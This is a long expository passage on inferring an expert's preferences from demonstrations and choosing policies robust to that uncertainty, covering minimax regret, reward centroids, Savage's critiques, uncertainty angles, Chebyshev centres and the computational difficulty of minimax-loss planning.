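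The second experiment is closer to the problem of an incomplete demonstration. A single demonstrator crossed a grid and kept to white cells, which suggested a preference for white over red but didn't show how bad red was. The planner could start in a corner that the demonstrator never visited, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. At λ = 0, the most cautious setting, the baseline version, which guards against falling short of the expert, avoided red completely. It became more willing to take the shortcut as λ rose. The first version, which guards against low returns, took a shortcut through a red cell even at λ = 0, because some of the candidate rewards penalised white cells too, and under those a long detour was the worse risk.

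Both versions did better than two earlier methods, one that makes the policy as random as the demonstrations allow and one that minimises the worst imitation gap. The earlier methods produced erratic policies, which sometimes took a long time to reach the exit. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the distribution that their own method had used for planning, and on the two quantities that it optimises. The comparison therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the policies would please a real demonstrator.

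Errors in the distribution also affect the policy the method chooses, and Brown and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety. Building the distribution was the slow part because it usually required solving the planning problem repeatedly. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the planning step to continuous states and actions by improving the policy in small increments instead of solving a linear program.

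### Why averaging needs only one reward function

In their September 2025 paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli argue for averaging without any cautious term. They call committing to one feasible reward a "best-case" method, since it works if the chosen reward happens to be the expert's. Formally, such a method minimises the smallest loss over the feasible set. This is an extremely weak test, because the all-zero reward is feasible when the expert is optimal, and so every policy passes. In one of their simulations, a planner used a randomly generated feasible reward in a new environment, and the resulting behaviour barely resembled the expert's.

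They also argue that minimising the worst-case loss can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. They offer less evidence for the first claim, because none of their simulations includes a worst-case method. In the two-route example, that criticism seems to fit maximin better, because an observer who minimises the largest loss still takes the expert's route a third of the time, while a maximin observer never does.

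Averaging is much simpler to carry out. Suppose the observer gives each feasible reward function *r* a weight w(r), and the weights sum to one. (For a continuous set, integrals replace the sums.) Then:

1. The average loss of a policy π is Σ w(r) × [max J(π′; r) − J(π; r)].
2. The first term in the brackets does not depend on π. Minimising the average loss is therefore the same as maximising Σ w(r) × J(π; r).
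3. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so this sum equals J(π; r̄), where r̄ = Σ w(r) × r.

The observer averages the reward functions once and then plans for the result, r̄, which is the centroid of the weighted set. The same policy is best on average for return, loss and imitation gap, so the difference between them no longer matters. Planning for a single reward function also never requires randomising, unless there is an additional constraint such as a cost limit.

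However, a good average does not limit the loss under any particular reward. If the weight on u₁ is 0.7, the averaging observer takes the expert's route and can lose 20, three times the guaranteed loss. Some Bayesian methods add a probabilistic guarantee. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plans with the average reward and aims for a policy whose loss is probably small, given what the learner has seen so far. This guarantee is weaker than a bound over the whole feasible set, and it depends on the prior.

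### The centroid for an optimal expert

For an optimal expert who always takes the same action in each state, Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior under which the centroid has a very simple form. Let A be the number of actions available in each state. After rescaling, the centroid is

- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visits,
- 0 for any other action in a state the expert visits,
- 1/A for every action in a state the expert never visits.

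The formula comes from splitting each reward function into two parts. One part depends on how valuable each state is, and the other is each action's shortfall relative to the best action in that state. The prior over state values is symmetric around zero, so the first part averages to zero. The shortfall is zero for the best action and negative for the others, which all have the same average under the prior, say −1.

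In a visited state, the expert's action is always the best, so its average shortfall is 0, and the average for each other action is −1. In an unvisited state, each of the A actions is the best under an equal share of the prior, so each has an average shortfall of −(1 − 1/A). Adding 1 to these averages gives the three values above.

For the commuter who always takes the motorway, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the motorway, 0 to the town road, and the same reward to both branches at the fork. If the motorway closes, the averaging planner is indifferent between the high street and the river road, and may take the same one every day. A planner who minimises the largest loss usually has a reason to mix the two roads.

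An observer can find the centroid from recorded runs alone, because it depends only on which states the expert visits and what the expert does there. Let *n* be the number of states the expert visits, and let *p* be the probability that a single run reaches the least likely of them. If the runs are long enough, ln(n/δ)/p of them suffice to find the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. With 20 states, a *p* of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is 60 runs.

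### What a neutral prior is neutral about

Earlier Bayesian work often gave equal weight to every reward function whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, a set that forms a cube. Lazzati and Metelli show that this seemingly neutral choice makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen anything.

The example has two states with two actions each. In the first state, the expert can stay or move permanently to the second. In the second state, both actions keep the expert there, so the expert only chooses which of two rewards to collect. There are four possible policies, and a uniform prior over them would give each a probability of 1/4.

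If the expert is very patient, the one-off reward for moving hardly matters, and the decision depends on three numbers: the reward for staying in the first state and the rewards for the two actions available in the second. Under the cube prior, all six orders of these numbers are equally likely. The policy that stays in the first state, and would take the first action if it were in the second state, is optimal only when staying has the highest reward and the first action has the next highest. This is one of the six orders, so the policy has probability 1/6. The policy that stays but would take the second action also has probability 1/6. The two policies that move are each optimal in two orders, so each has probability 1/3.

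Whether this is a bias depends on what the observer wants to weight equally, reward functions or policies. Both are reasonable starting points, but they conflict in this example. The second state offers two chances of a high reward and the first offers only one, so an expert with randomly drawn rewards would move more often.

Lazzati and Metelli's own prior gives all deterministic policies the same weight in the expert's environment. But they show that it can give policies different weights in a new environment, where the observer has to act. With one setting of the limits in their example, one policy gets about 40% of the weight and the other about 60%.

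Lazzati and Metelli also consider a version of their prior that weights the policies unequally. The unequal weights change the centroid's rewards only in states that the expert does not visit, so an observer's arbitrary assumptions have the most influence where there is no evidence to correct them.

### What the grid simulations establish

Lazzati and Metelli tested their centroids on 10 × 10 grids with five actions (four arrows and an option to stay put). In the new environment the arrows were reversed, so "left" moved the agent right. Some tests also changed the starting cell, the discount factor or which cells the agent could enter. The planner had access to the expert's exact behaviour in every visited cell.

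The centroid policy tended to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert had taken them, much like a policy designed to match the expert's occupancy measure as closely as possible. The two differed when the agent started away from the expert's path or met an obstacle. The matching policy headed for the cells that the expert had visited most, while the centroid policy headed for any visited cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the centroid policy went to nearby cells instead of going around an obstacle, but with a factor of 0.99 it went around. Copying the expert's action in each cell without replanning for the new environment produced behaviour that Lazzati and Metelli describe as quite meaningless.

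None of these tests reports a loss under a true reward function, so the only sign that the method serves the expert well is that the agent's behaviour resembles the expert's. That resemblance is hard to interpret when the arrows are reversed. The centroid rewards pressing "right" in a cell where the expert pressed "right", even though the button now moves the agent left. An expert who had pressed "right" in order to move right would now want the agent to press "left".

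## Arguments for and against minimising the largest loss

In the two-route example, each of five sensible-looking rules gave its own answer, so an observer needs a reason to minimise the largest loss instead of following another rule. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The expert's real utility is in the feasible set.
2. The observer has no justified probabilities for the utilities in the set.
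3. A loss of 1 means the same under every utility in the set.
4. The thing to limit is the largest loss, and not, for example, the lowest return.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), defended the rule in some cases but not all. He imagined a critic who recommends a different choice because of long experience or a tip from a broker. Someone who follows the rule can answer that their choice can lose at most W*, while the critic's might lose far more. Savage thought this answer could settle the matter when W* is small and the critic's choice could lose many times as much in circumstances that are not incredible. But in a new preface written in 1971, he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

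### How wide to make the set

The guarantee fails if the set of utilities doesn't contain the expert's real one. A wider set is more likely to contain it, but can also make the rule useless. Savage described a manufacturer of paper napkins who must decide how much to spend on checking quality without knowing how the public will react to bad napkins. If he applied the rule rigorously to every possible reaction, he would have to leave the business.

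Savage's solution was to use personal judgement for the public's reaction and keep the minimax rule for the quality of the product. Someone observing an expert can similarly discard utilities that nobody familiar with the task would take seriously and apply the rule to the rest. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the rule needs no probabilities, because the observer has to judge which utilities are too unlikely to include.

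### Likely and far-fetched utilities

The rule gives every utility in the set full weight, however unlikely it is. Savage's example was an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it can each lose one unit, so following the rule means tossing a fair coin to decide. Savage expected his readers to consider betting against obsolescence a very sound investment.

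A Bayesian would assign probabilities, even rough ones, and choose the policy with the best average value. Bayesians can also point out that the minimax-loss policy is a best choice under particular probabilities. In the two-route example, these are 2/3 for u₁ and 1/3 for u₂. They give every mix of the routes the same average value and make the smallest achievable average loss as large as possible. An observer who follows the rule acts like someone who holds these probabilities, although no evidence supports them. Savage used such weights to calculate minimax choices but saw no convincing interpretation of them, so a defender of the rule can treat them as a by-product of the calculation.

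Defenders also reply that no prior is neutral. Suppose the observer gives u₁ and u₂ equal weight. The expert's route then averages 85 and the alternative 90, so the observer takes the alternative. If the observer instead lists three versions of u₁ that differ only in ways unrelated to the routes, and gives all four utilities equal weight, the expert's route averages 92.5 and the observer switches to it. Each route's largest loss stays the same however many versions the observer lists.

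A Bayesian can answer that probabilities should come from judgement, not from counting the items on a list. Savage agreed, but he admitted that his judgements were sometimes too vague to act on, and he found the minimax rule most attractive in those cases.

Halpern and Leung proposed a middle course in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) and used it again in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2016). They give each probability distribution in a set a weight between 0 and 1, multiply the expected loss under each distribution by its weight, and minimise the largest result. In the two-route example, an observer could give u₁ a weight of 1 and u₂ a weight of 1/4. The largest weighted loss of the expert's route then falls from 20 to 5, and the probability of taking that route rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

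The weights also let the observer learn. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and 80 of the first 100 tosses are heads. Updating each possible chance separately leaves this range unchanged, because a coin with a fixed 0.1 chance of heads still has that chance after 100 tosses. Halpern and Leung instead raise the weights of the chances that fit the tosses well. Economists who study treatment choice have tried other combinations. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* describes the minimax principle as the common approach but cites a 2026 method that combines minimax and quasi-Bayesian criteria.

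### Losses in different units

The third premise wasn't a problem for Savage, because his decision-maker knows their own utility and is uncertain only about the facts. He also applied the rule to groups such as juries, but assumed that their members share a utility and disagree about the facts. An observer who doesn't know the expert's utility has to compare losses under different utilities, and can't tell from the expert's choices how to scale those utilities against each other.

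As with counting the commuter's time in seconds, a change of scale can alter the choice without altering any preference. If the observer multiplies u₂ by ten, the expert's route can lose 200 instead of 20, and the probability of taking it falls from 1/3 to 10/(200 + 10), or about 0.05. (The slack for u₂ has to grow in proportion, since otherwise the larger shortfall would remove u₂ from the feasible set.)

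Multiplying a utility by ten has the same effect on the choice as giving it ten times the weight in Halpern and Leung's method. So an observer who puts every utility on a common scale has decided how much each one counts, even if they refuse to assign probabilities.

There are several ways to set the scale:

- **Limit the rewards.** Researchers often require every reward to lie between −1 and 1. If the expert is exactly optimal, any multiple of a feasible reward function is feasible too, until it reaches the limits. The worst case therefore stretches each reward function until its largest entry is 1 or −1. A reward function with one overriding concern, such as avoiding a collision, then has little room for its other concerns, and losses on those count for little.
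- **Use the range of available policies.** The observer gives the best available policy a value of 1 under every utility and the worst a value of 0. With two options that are each better under some utility, both can then lose 1, so the answer is always a fair coin toss. Learning that juice is at most 0.4 better than coffee would make no difference.
- **Fix two reference outcomes.** The observer gives one outcome a value of 1 and another a value of 0 under every utility. A loss of 0.1 then matters as much as a fall of ten percentage points in the chance of getting the better outcome instead of the worse one.

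Reference outcomes have the clearest meaning, but the observer usually needs more than demonstrations to use them. Regan and Boutilier point out that their yes-or-no questions about rewards can take the form of a standard gamble, in which the user chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery. Using reference outcomes still assumes that the difference between the two matters equally under every utility. This assumption is harmless if a venture can only succeed or fail. Savage credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the observation that success can then have a value of 1 and failure 0 without loss of generality. If the observer knows what the expert would count as success, every loss is a reduction in the probability of success.

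### Why limit the loss

Regan and Boutilier prefer to judge a policy by its loss rather than its return, because loss doesn't penalise a policy for a low return that no other policy could have improved on under the same reward function.

Savage illustrated a further reason with a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one is worth 1 if sound and −10 if defective. Under maximin, the owner throws away the old ladder even if a test finds it sound, unless the test is infallible, because any chance of using a defective ladder makes the worst return lower than −1. Under the minimax-loss rule, the owner has a reason to test. Throwing away a sound ladder loses 2 and using a defective one loses 9. If the test is wrong 1% of the time, an owner who follows it has an expected loss of at most 0.09.

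However, reducing the largest loss slightly can mean much larger losses elsewhere. Savage gives an example, which he attributes to Herman Rubin, of estimating a coin's chance of heads when the loss is the square of the error. The usual estimate is the proportion of heads so far, and the minimax-loss estimate is slightly closer to one half. After 100,000 tosses, the minimax-loss estimate reduces the largest expected loss by about 0.6%. But if the true chance of heads is 0.8, its expected loss is about 55% higher than that of the usual estimate. Savage concluded that minimising the largest loss is at best a rule of thumb. One remedy is to accept a slightly larger worst case for better results elsewhere, but he objected that the size of this allowance would be personal and ill defined.

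### When a new option changes the choice

Loss depends on the best available option, so adding an option can change the choice between the existing ones. Suppose there are two feasible utilities and the observer cannot randomise.

| Option | Value under the first utility | Value under the second | Largest loss with A and B available | Largest loss with A, B and C available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
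| A | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| C | 14 | −3 | – | 10 |

The observer chooses B when only A and B are available, but switches to A when C is added, without choosing C. Randomising doesn't remove the problem. With only A and B available, a randomising observer chooses A with probability 6/13. Once C is added, the observer chooses B or C with equal probability and never chooses A.

The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. Savage compared the behaviour to that of a customer who buys duck instead of chicken because the butcher also sells geese. He accepted that a rule with this property cannot be said to pick out the best option, but thought it could still be a useful compromise. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might reasonably settle on duck after learning that goose was available. The committee comparison suits the feasible set quite well, with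 each utility corresponding to a committee member.

C is also relevant to the choice because it raises the best attainable value under the first utility from 10 to 14. B therefore falls 10 short instead of 6. A new option that doesn't raise the best value under any feasible utility leaves the existing losses unchanged.

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, rejects Chernoff's requirement. He argues that a decision-maker needs to choose reasonably from the available options and has no reason to care whether that choice is consistent with choices from imaginary menus. He adds that Chernoff relied on introspection and did not show that menu dependence makes anyone worse off.

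Manski also shows that apparently inconsistent choices can be a sensible way to spread risk. A farmer has three identical fields. One can grow corn or soy, another can grow soy or lie fallow, and the third can grow corn or lie fallow. Corn earns 2 per field in one state of the world and loses 1 in the other, soy does the reverse, and fallow land earns nothing. If the farmer plants corn in the first field and soy in the second and leaves the third fallow, the choices seem to form a cycle: corn over soy, soy over fallow, fallow over corn. But they guarantee a total profit of 1, and no other plan has a smaller largest loss. (Reversing all three choices does equally well.)

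This defence is good when the menu is fixed but weaker when other people can influence the menu, because someone who wants the observer to choose A instead of B only has to make C available. The only advice Manski thinks everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options, such as one that is never better than another and sometimes worse. He regards minimising the largest loss as one of several reasonable ways to choose among the rest.

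The alternatives to the rule have problems of their own:

| Requirement | Maximin | Minimax loss | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new option doesn't change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding a constant to one utility changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listing the same utility twice changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

Theorists have studied such conflicts since at least *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), which examined decision criteria through axioms. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a criterion should have and notes that none of the common criteria has them all. An iterated version of the minimax-loss rule does, but only for decision problems that meet further conditions. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats this kind of menu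 dependence as a sign of uncertainty that a person hasn't reduced to a single set of probabilities.

### Menus in tasks with several steps

In a task with several steps, the menu is the set of policies that the observer can still carry out, and it shrinks as the task proceeds. If the observer recalculates after each step, the rule can reject a plan that it selected earlier, even though the observer has learned nothing new.

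Halpern and Leung give the example of a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard or easy. The numbers below fit their conditions.

| Plan | Value if the exam is hard | Value if it is easy | Largest loss on day one | Largest loss on day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 9 | 0 | 7 | No longer possible |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Play on both days | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

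On the first day, the student decides to play and then study. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible, so the student no longer measures the loss from a hard exam against that plan. Playing again now has the smaller largest loss, and the student doesn't study at all. If the student still compared the remaining plans with studying on both days, the largest losses would still be 5 for studying and 7 for playing again, and the student would study as planned.

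Halpern and Leung prove that keeping the original menu prevents such reversals as long as no new information arrives. When information does arrive, preventing them also requires the decision-maker's beliefs to meet a further condition. Some decision theorists object that it is irrational to care about opportunities that no longer exist. An observer can avoid the dispute by choosing a whole policy at the start and following it to the end, as the definition of worst-case suboptimality assumes. But this is harder to justify if the observer learns more about the expert's preferences along the way.

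### When randomising is worth it

Randomising can be common sense, as another of Savage's examples shows. Two of three numbered coins are of one denomination and the third is of another, and a player must guess the denomination of the odd one. The player loses 8 for a wrong guess and 1 for inspecting a coin. Without inspecting, the player can do no better than guess at random, with an expected loss of 4. Always inspecting coin 1 is worse, because that coin may be the odd one. But if the player inspects a coin chosen at random and guesses the opposite denomination, the guess is wrong only a third of the time, and the expected loss is about 3.7 whichever coin is the odd one. Statisticians choose samples at random for similar reasons.

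Tossing a coin to make the final decision is harder to defend. In the two-route example, the guaranteed loss of 6.7 is an average that never occurs on a single trip. If u₂ is correct, the observer loses 20 with probability 1/3 and otherwise loses nothing. An observer who simply takes the alternative never loses more than 10. For a single irreversible decision, a smaller maximum loss may matter more than a lower average.

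An observer who faces many similar decisions can divide them between the options instead of choosing at random, as a health planner can divide patients between treatments. Over 30 trips, for example, the observer could take the expert's route ten times and the alternative twenty times. The average loss is then certain to be 6.7 per trip under either utility. This works only if the total loss is the sum of the losses from each decision, and if no single bad outcome could prevent the later decisions.

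A one-off coin toss also requires the observer to commit to the result. If the toss selects the expert's route, which can lose 20, the observer has a reason to ignore it and take the alternative, which can lose only 10. Savage noticed a similar weakness in group decisions. He imagined two people who must place a joint bet on an election, one sure that 55% of voters favour one side and the other equally sure that 55% favour the other. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each believes the chance that the sample will favour the wrong side is only about 0.0008. But once they have seen the sample, one of them will want to break the agreement.

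## How the spread of possible preferences limits any guarantee

One policy can do well under all the feasible utilities when they mostly agree, but not when they disagree sharply. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, express this disagreement as an angle and use it to work out how large the loss can be. They have in mind cases where an observer sees an expert's choices but never the payoffs. For example, a senior doctor might review a colleague's decision and name a better treatment without anyone learning how the patient fared.

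### Preferences as directions

Suppose each option has a list of numerical features and a utility is a weighted sum of them. Doubling every weight changes no choice, so only the direction of the weight vector matters, and Besbes and colleagues give every vector a length of 1. In a Markov decision process, each policy is an option, and its features are expected totals over a run.

If only minutes and traffic lights matter to the commuter, and the commuter likes neither, the possible utilities fill a quarter of a circle, from caring only about minutes to caring only about lights. The motorway has the fewest minutes and the fewest lights, so the daily trips rule out none of these utilities.

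The next step is to find the narrowest round cone that contains the feasible set. The uncertainty angle, α, is half the cone's opening angle, and the circumcentre is the cone's axis. For the commuter, α is 45° and the circumcentre gives a minute and a traffic light equal weight. An observer who follows the circumcentre policy treats the circumcentre as the expert's real utility and picks the best option under it.

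Besbes and colleagues prove that, in any target task where no two options are more than 1 apart, the circumcentre policy loses at most sin α if α is below 90°, and at most 1 otherwise. The bound is weaker for an observer who picks an arbitrary member of the feasible set, because that member can be as far as 2α from the truth.

| Uncertainty angle α | Largest loss with the circumcentre | Bound for an arbitrary feasible utility |
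|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 1 |
| 90° or more | 1 | 1 |

No policy can lose more than 1 in a task of this size, so a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. Observing a single choice between two options gives a bound of 1, because it rules out only half of all directions and α is still 90°. Knowing that every feature is desirable gives a tighter bound, but the bound rises with the number of features, from 0.71 with two to 0.82 with three and 0.95 with ten.

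Unlike the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli use for averaging, the circumcentre depends only on the feasible set's outermost members.

### Where the sine comes from

Besbes and colleagues prove the upper bound with matrices, but a shorter proof exists. Let *u* be the expert's real utility vector, *v* the vector the observer optimises, and θ the angle between them, which is at most 90°. Let *d* be the features of the best option minus those of the chosen one.

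1. The length of *d* is at most 1, because no two options are further apart than that.
2. The chosen option is the best one under *v*, so v·d ≤ 0.
3. The vector *u* equals cos θ × v + sin θ × n, where *n* has length 1 and is at right angles to *v*.
4. The loss is therefore u·d = cos θ × (v·d) + sin θ × (n·d). The first term is at most 0 and the second is at most sin θ.

If *v* is the circumcentre, every feasible utility is within α of it, so the loss is at most sin α. For angles above 90°, the cosine is negative, so step 4 fails and only the general limit of 1 applies.

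For the matching lower bound, Besbes and colleagues take a feasible set that fills the whole cone. The observer chooses between two options that are a distance of 1 apart, and the difference between them is perpendicular to the cone's axis. The two options are equally good under the circumcentre, but the cone also contains a utility tilted by α towards the first option and another tilted by α towards the second. Under each of these utilities, the option it is tilted towards is better by sin α, so the observer can lose sin α whichever option they pick.

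For feasible sets of other shapes, the theorem gives only the upper bound. The lower bound also assumes that the observer picks one option without randomising. Tossing a coin between the two options would halve the largest expected loss, as it did with coffee and juice, so in this example the circumcentre policy can lose twice as much as a minimax-loss policy that randomises.

### A different centre for noisy data

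Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, raise two practical objections to the circumcentre. When the feasible set has flat sides, even finding the largest angle between a given direction and the set is NP-hard. And if no utility explains all the expert's choices, the feasible set is empty and has no circumcentre.

They propose the incentre instead, which is the direction inside the feasible set that lies furthest from its boundary. Each side of the set comes from one of the expert's observed choices, so staying away from the sides protects the observer against errors in the data. The circumcentre protects against an unlucky true utility. The two can differ considerably, and Besbes and colleagues give an example with three features in which the circumcentre lies on the boundary of the feasible set. (This also makes it a poor guide when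 the observer learns from a long series of tasks, the setting of *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026).)

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues report better results for the incentre in some of their experiments, which is a good reason to use it when the records are unreliable. But the largest angle from the incentre to a feasible utility is never smaller than α, so the incentre cannot improve on the worst-case bound.

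### One known task or every possible task

The sine bound covers the worst task that anyone could set. An observer who knows the target task can often guarantee much more.

Suppose the motorway closes. The high street takes 5 minutes less than the river road but has 3 more traffic lights, so the two options are √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8, apart. The general bound is 5.8 × 0.71, or about 4.1. Under the circumcentre, the high street totals 30 + 9 = 39 and the river road 35 + 6 = 41, so the observer takes the high street, which has the lower total, and can lose at most 3. With the minimax-loss mix of the two roads, the observer can lose at most 1.9. If the motorway stays open, the observer can take it and lose nothing, although the uncertainty angle is still 45°.

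The circumcentre also depends on the units. If the observer measures time in hours instead of minutes, an hour gets the same weight as a traffic light, and the observer takes the river road.

Part of the angle may not affect any choice. In the tea example, one feasible utility gives all three drinks the same high value and another gives them all the same low value. These utilities point in opposite directions, so α cannot be below 90° and the bound is 1. But if the expert always gets exactly one drink, the difference between them never affects which drink is best. Removing the component that the drinks share reduces α to 60° and the bound to 0.87. A task with only coffee and juice reaches that bound if the observer must pick one outright, while a task that includes tea has no loss.

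*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of correction for decision processes by projecting each reward function onto the space of the environment's occupancy measures before measuring angles. The projection removes components that no policy can affect. *STARC* (2023) presents a family of related distances between reward functions. The worst-case loss from confusing two reward functions is small if and only if they are close under these distances.

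Karwowski and colleagues also trained policies on imperfect reward functions with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to stronger optimisation, which can push a policy into a different corner of the set of occupancy measures. The circumcentre policy has the same weakness because it optimises a single vector as far as possible, whereas the minimax-loss policy can stop between corners.

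For a known task, the observer may also need little evidence. The statistician David Blackwell's 1953 standard ranks one data set above another only if it allows decisions at least as good in every possible task. Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, require only that the data identify the best decision in one task, which they model as a linear program with unknown costs. They prove that a data set is sufficient exactly when it and prior knowledge together cover every cost direction that could change the best solution.

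Their example is a city planning an underground line between two points in the north. The planners need to survey some possible routes, but ground conditions far to the south are unlikely to matter. The surveys measure costs directly, so they are stronger evidence than an expert's choices. But an observer of an expert also needs to resolve only the disagreements that affect the target task.

### How uninformative the evidence is

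An observer might want to do something other than choose a policy. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli describe each use of a learned reward function by what the observer must produce and the loss from getting it wrong.

| Use | What the observer produces | Loss if the real reward function is *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in a new environment | A policy | The best attainable value minus the policy's value |
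| Imitating a given policy | A policy | The size of the difference between the two policies' values |
| Judging how much better one policy is than another | A number | The distance between that number and the real difference |
| Learning the reward function itself | A reward function | The distance between it and *r* |

The uninformativeness of the evidence for a use is the smallest worst-case loss that any answer can achieve:

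uninformativeness = min over answers *x* of [ max over feasible *r* of L(r, x) ].

For the first use, this is the guaranteed loss W*. The same evidence can be perfect for one purpose and poor for another. The commuter's trips have an uninformativeness of 0 for planning with the motorway open and 1.9 for planning with it closed. If the observer instead has to estimate how much better the high street is than the river road, the answer could be anything from −3, if only lights matter, to 5, if only minutes matter. The best estimate is the midpoint, 1, which can be wrong by up to 4.

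Skalse and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question, whether all the feasible rewards lead to the same answer. A numerical measure lets the observer accept some disagreement if the possible loss is small enough.

Assuming that the expert is optimal, rather than nearly optimal, can also lower the uninformativeness, but the measure does not include the risk that the assumption is false. Lazzati and Metelli therefore prefer collecting more evidence, and accept a stronger assumption only if it is realistic.

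### When the best answer lies outside the feasible set

Sometimes the observer has to settle on a reward function before knowing exactly how anyone will use it. The robust choice is then a Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, meaning a reward function whose largest loss over the set is as small as possible. That loss is the Chebyshev radius. The set's diameter is the largest loss possible when the observer picks an arbitrary feasible reward. The circumcentre is a Chebyshev centre with angle as the measure of distance. (Other authors, including Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, use "Chebyshev centre" for the centre of the largest ball that fits inside a set, which is closer to the incentre.)

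A Chebyshev centre need not be feasible. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with three actions and two feasible rewards:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feasible reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second feasible reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A robust choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A planner who uses the first reward takes action 1, and loses 1 if the second reward is correct. The reverse mistake also leads to a loss of 1. The robust reward, in the last row, makes action 3 the best, and action 3 loses only 0.5 in either case. This reward is useful for getting a good policy, but it is not a plausible account of the expert's preferences, because neither feasible reward ranks action 3 first. Even if the feasible set also included every average of the two rewards, action 3 could at most tie with the others.

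How much the centre helps depends on the kind of loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the radius is at least half the diameter, so the robust choice can at most halve the worst case. Heinrich Jung proved in 1901 that for straight-line distance the radius is less than 71% of the diameter, so there the robust choice always reduces the worst case by at least 29%.

Planning losses do not behave like distances, and choosing the right reward can eliminate them entirely. When the expert is optimal and the planner faces the same task, the feasible set includes a constant reward, and a planner who uses it may pick a terrible policy. If the planner instead uses a reward that makes only the expert's policy optimal, it copies the expert and loses nothing.

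### Estimating the strength of a preference

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the third use in the table of uses, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations from nearly optimal experts and firm comparisons between trajectories or between policies. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how often each policy visits each state and takes each action, and how the demonstrators' environments respond to their actions.
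2. Find the smallest difference in value between the two policies under any feasible reward, *m*, and the largest, *M*.
3. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as the estimate and half the range, (M − m)/2, as the worst-case error.

The second step is manageable because the difference in value is linear in the reward and the feasible set is convex. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward to raise or lower the difference and adjusting the penalties for breaking the conditions set by the evidence. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their proof requires a reward that meets every condition by some margin. It doesn't cover demonstrations with zero slack, because no reward can make an expert better than optimal.

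In one example, a simulated person called Alice values balls, squares and triangles at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. These items lie on a road with three lanes, and a trip lasts five steps. Rob-ReL used six pieces of evidence to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. Rob-ReL found that it could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so it estimated 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82.

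An observer who picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64, if that reward were at one end of the range and the true reward at the other. With Alice's actual preferences, the largest possible error from such a choice was about 1.01, while Rob-ReL's error was 0.19. Rob-ReL was given the exact policies and environment, so the example does not test the first step.

The range from −0.62 to 1.02 includes zero, so the evidence did not establish which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL does not choose a policy either. If steering right and steering left were the only options, the two ends of the range would be enough to choose between them. Steering right could lose at most 0.62 and steering left at most 1.02, so the formula for two options would give steering right a probability of 0.62 and guarantee a loss of at most 0.39. But a driver can also change lanes along the way,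 and the loss is measured against the best of all these policies, which can differ for each feasible reward.

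## Computing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss

The formula for two options gives the minimax-loss policy directly, but most tasks have far more than two policies. A task with ten states and five actions has almost ten million deterministic policies, and the best one can change from one feasible reward to another. An observer therefore needs a method that finds the minimax-loss policy without comparing every pair of policies.

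### Why losses are harder to handle than returns

Suppose the feasible set is a polytope, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities. Under maximin, an adversary picks the feasible reward function *r* that minimises the policy's expected reward. Expected reward is linear in *r*, so the adversary's problem is a linear program. The planner's choice of occupancy measure is linear too, so duality (a standard way of rewriting a minimum as an equivalent maximum) merges the two problems into one linear program. Minimising the worst-case imitation gap is just as easy, because the adversary compares the planner with one fixed policy. Methods for copying an expert from records can use this fact.

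To make the loss as large as possible, the adversary must choose a reward function *r* and the best policy for it together. A policy's loss is V(r) − J(π; r), where V(r) is the best attainable value under *r*. V(r) is the largest of many linear functions, so it is convex in *r*, and so is the loss. A convex function can be hard to maximise because it can have several separate peaks. Suppose the observer serves coffee or juice with equal probability and knows that juice is at most 0.4 better than coffee. The loss is half the difference between the drinks, whichever is better. If the adversary starts from a reward function that slightly favours juice and makes small changes that increase the loss, the search ends where juice is 0.4 better and the loss is 0.2. The true maximum is 0.5, at the other end of the range, where coffee is 1 better.

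Only the adversary's half of the problem is hard, because the planner is minimising a convex function.
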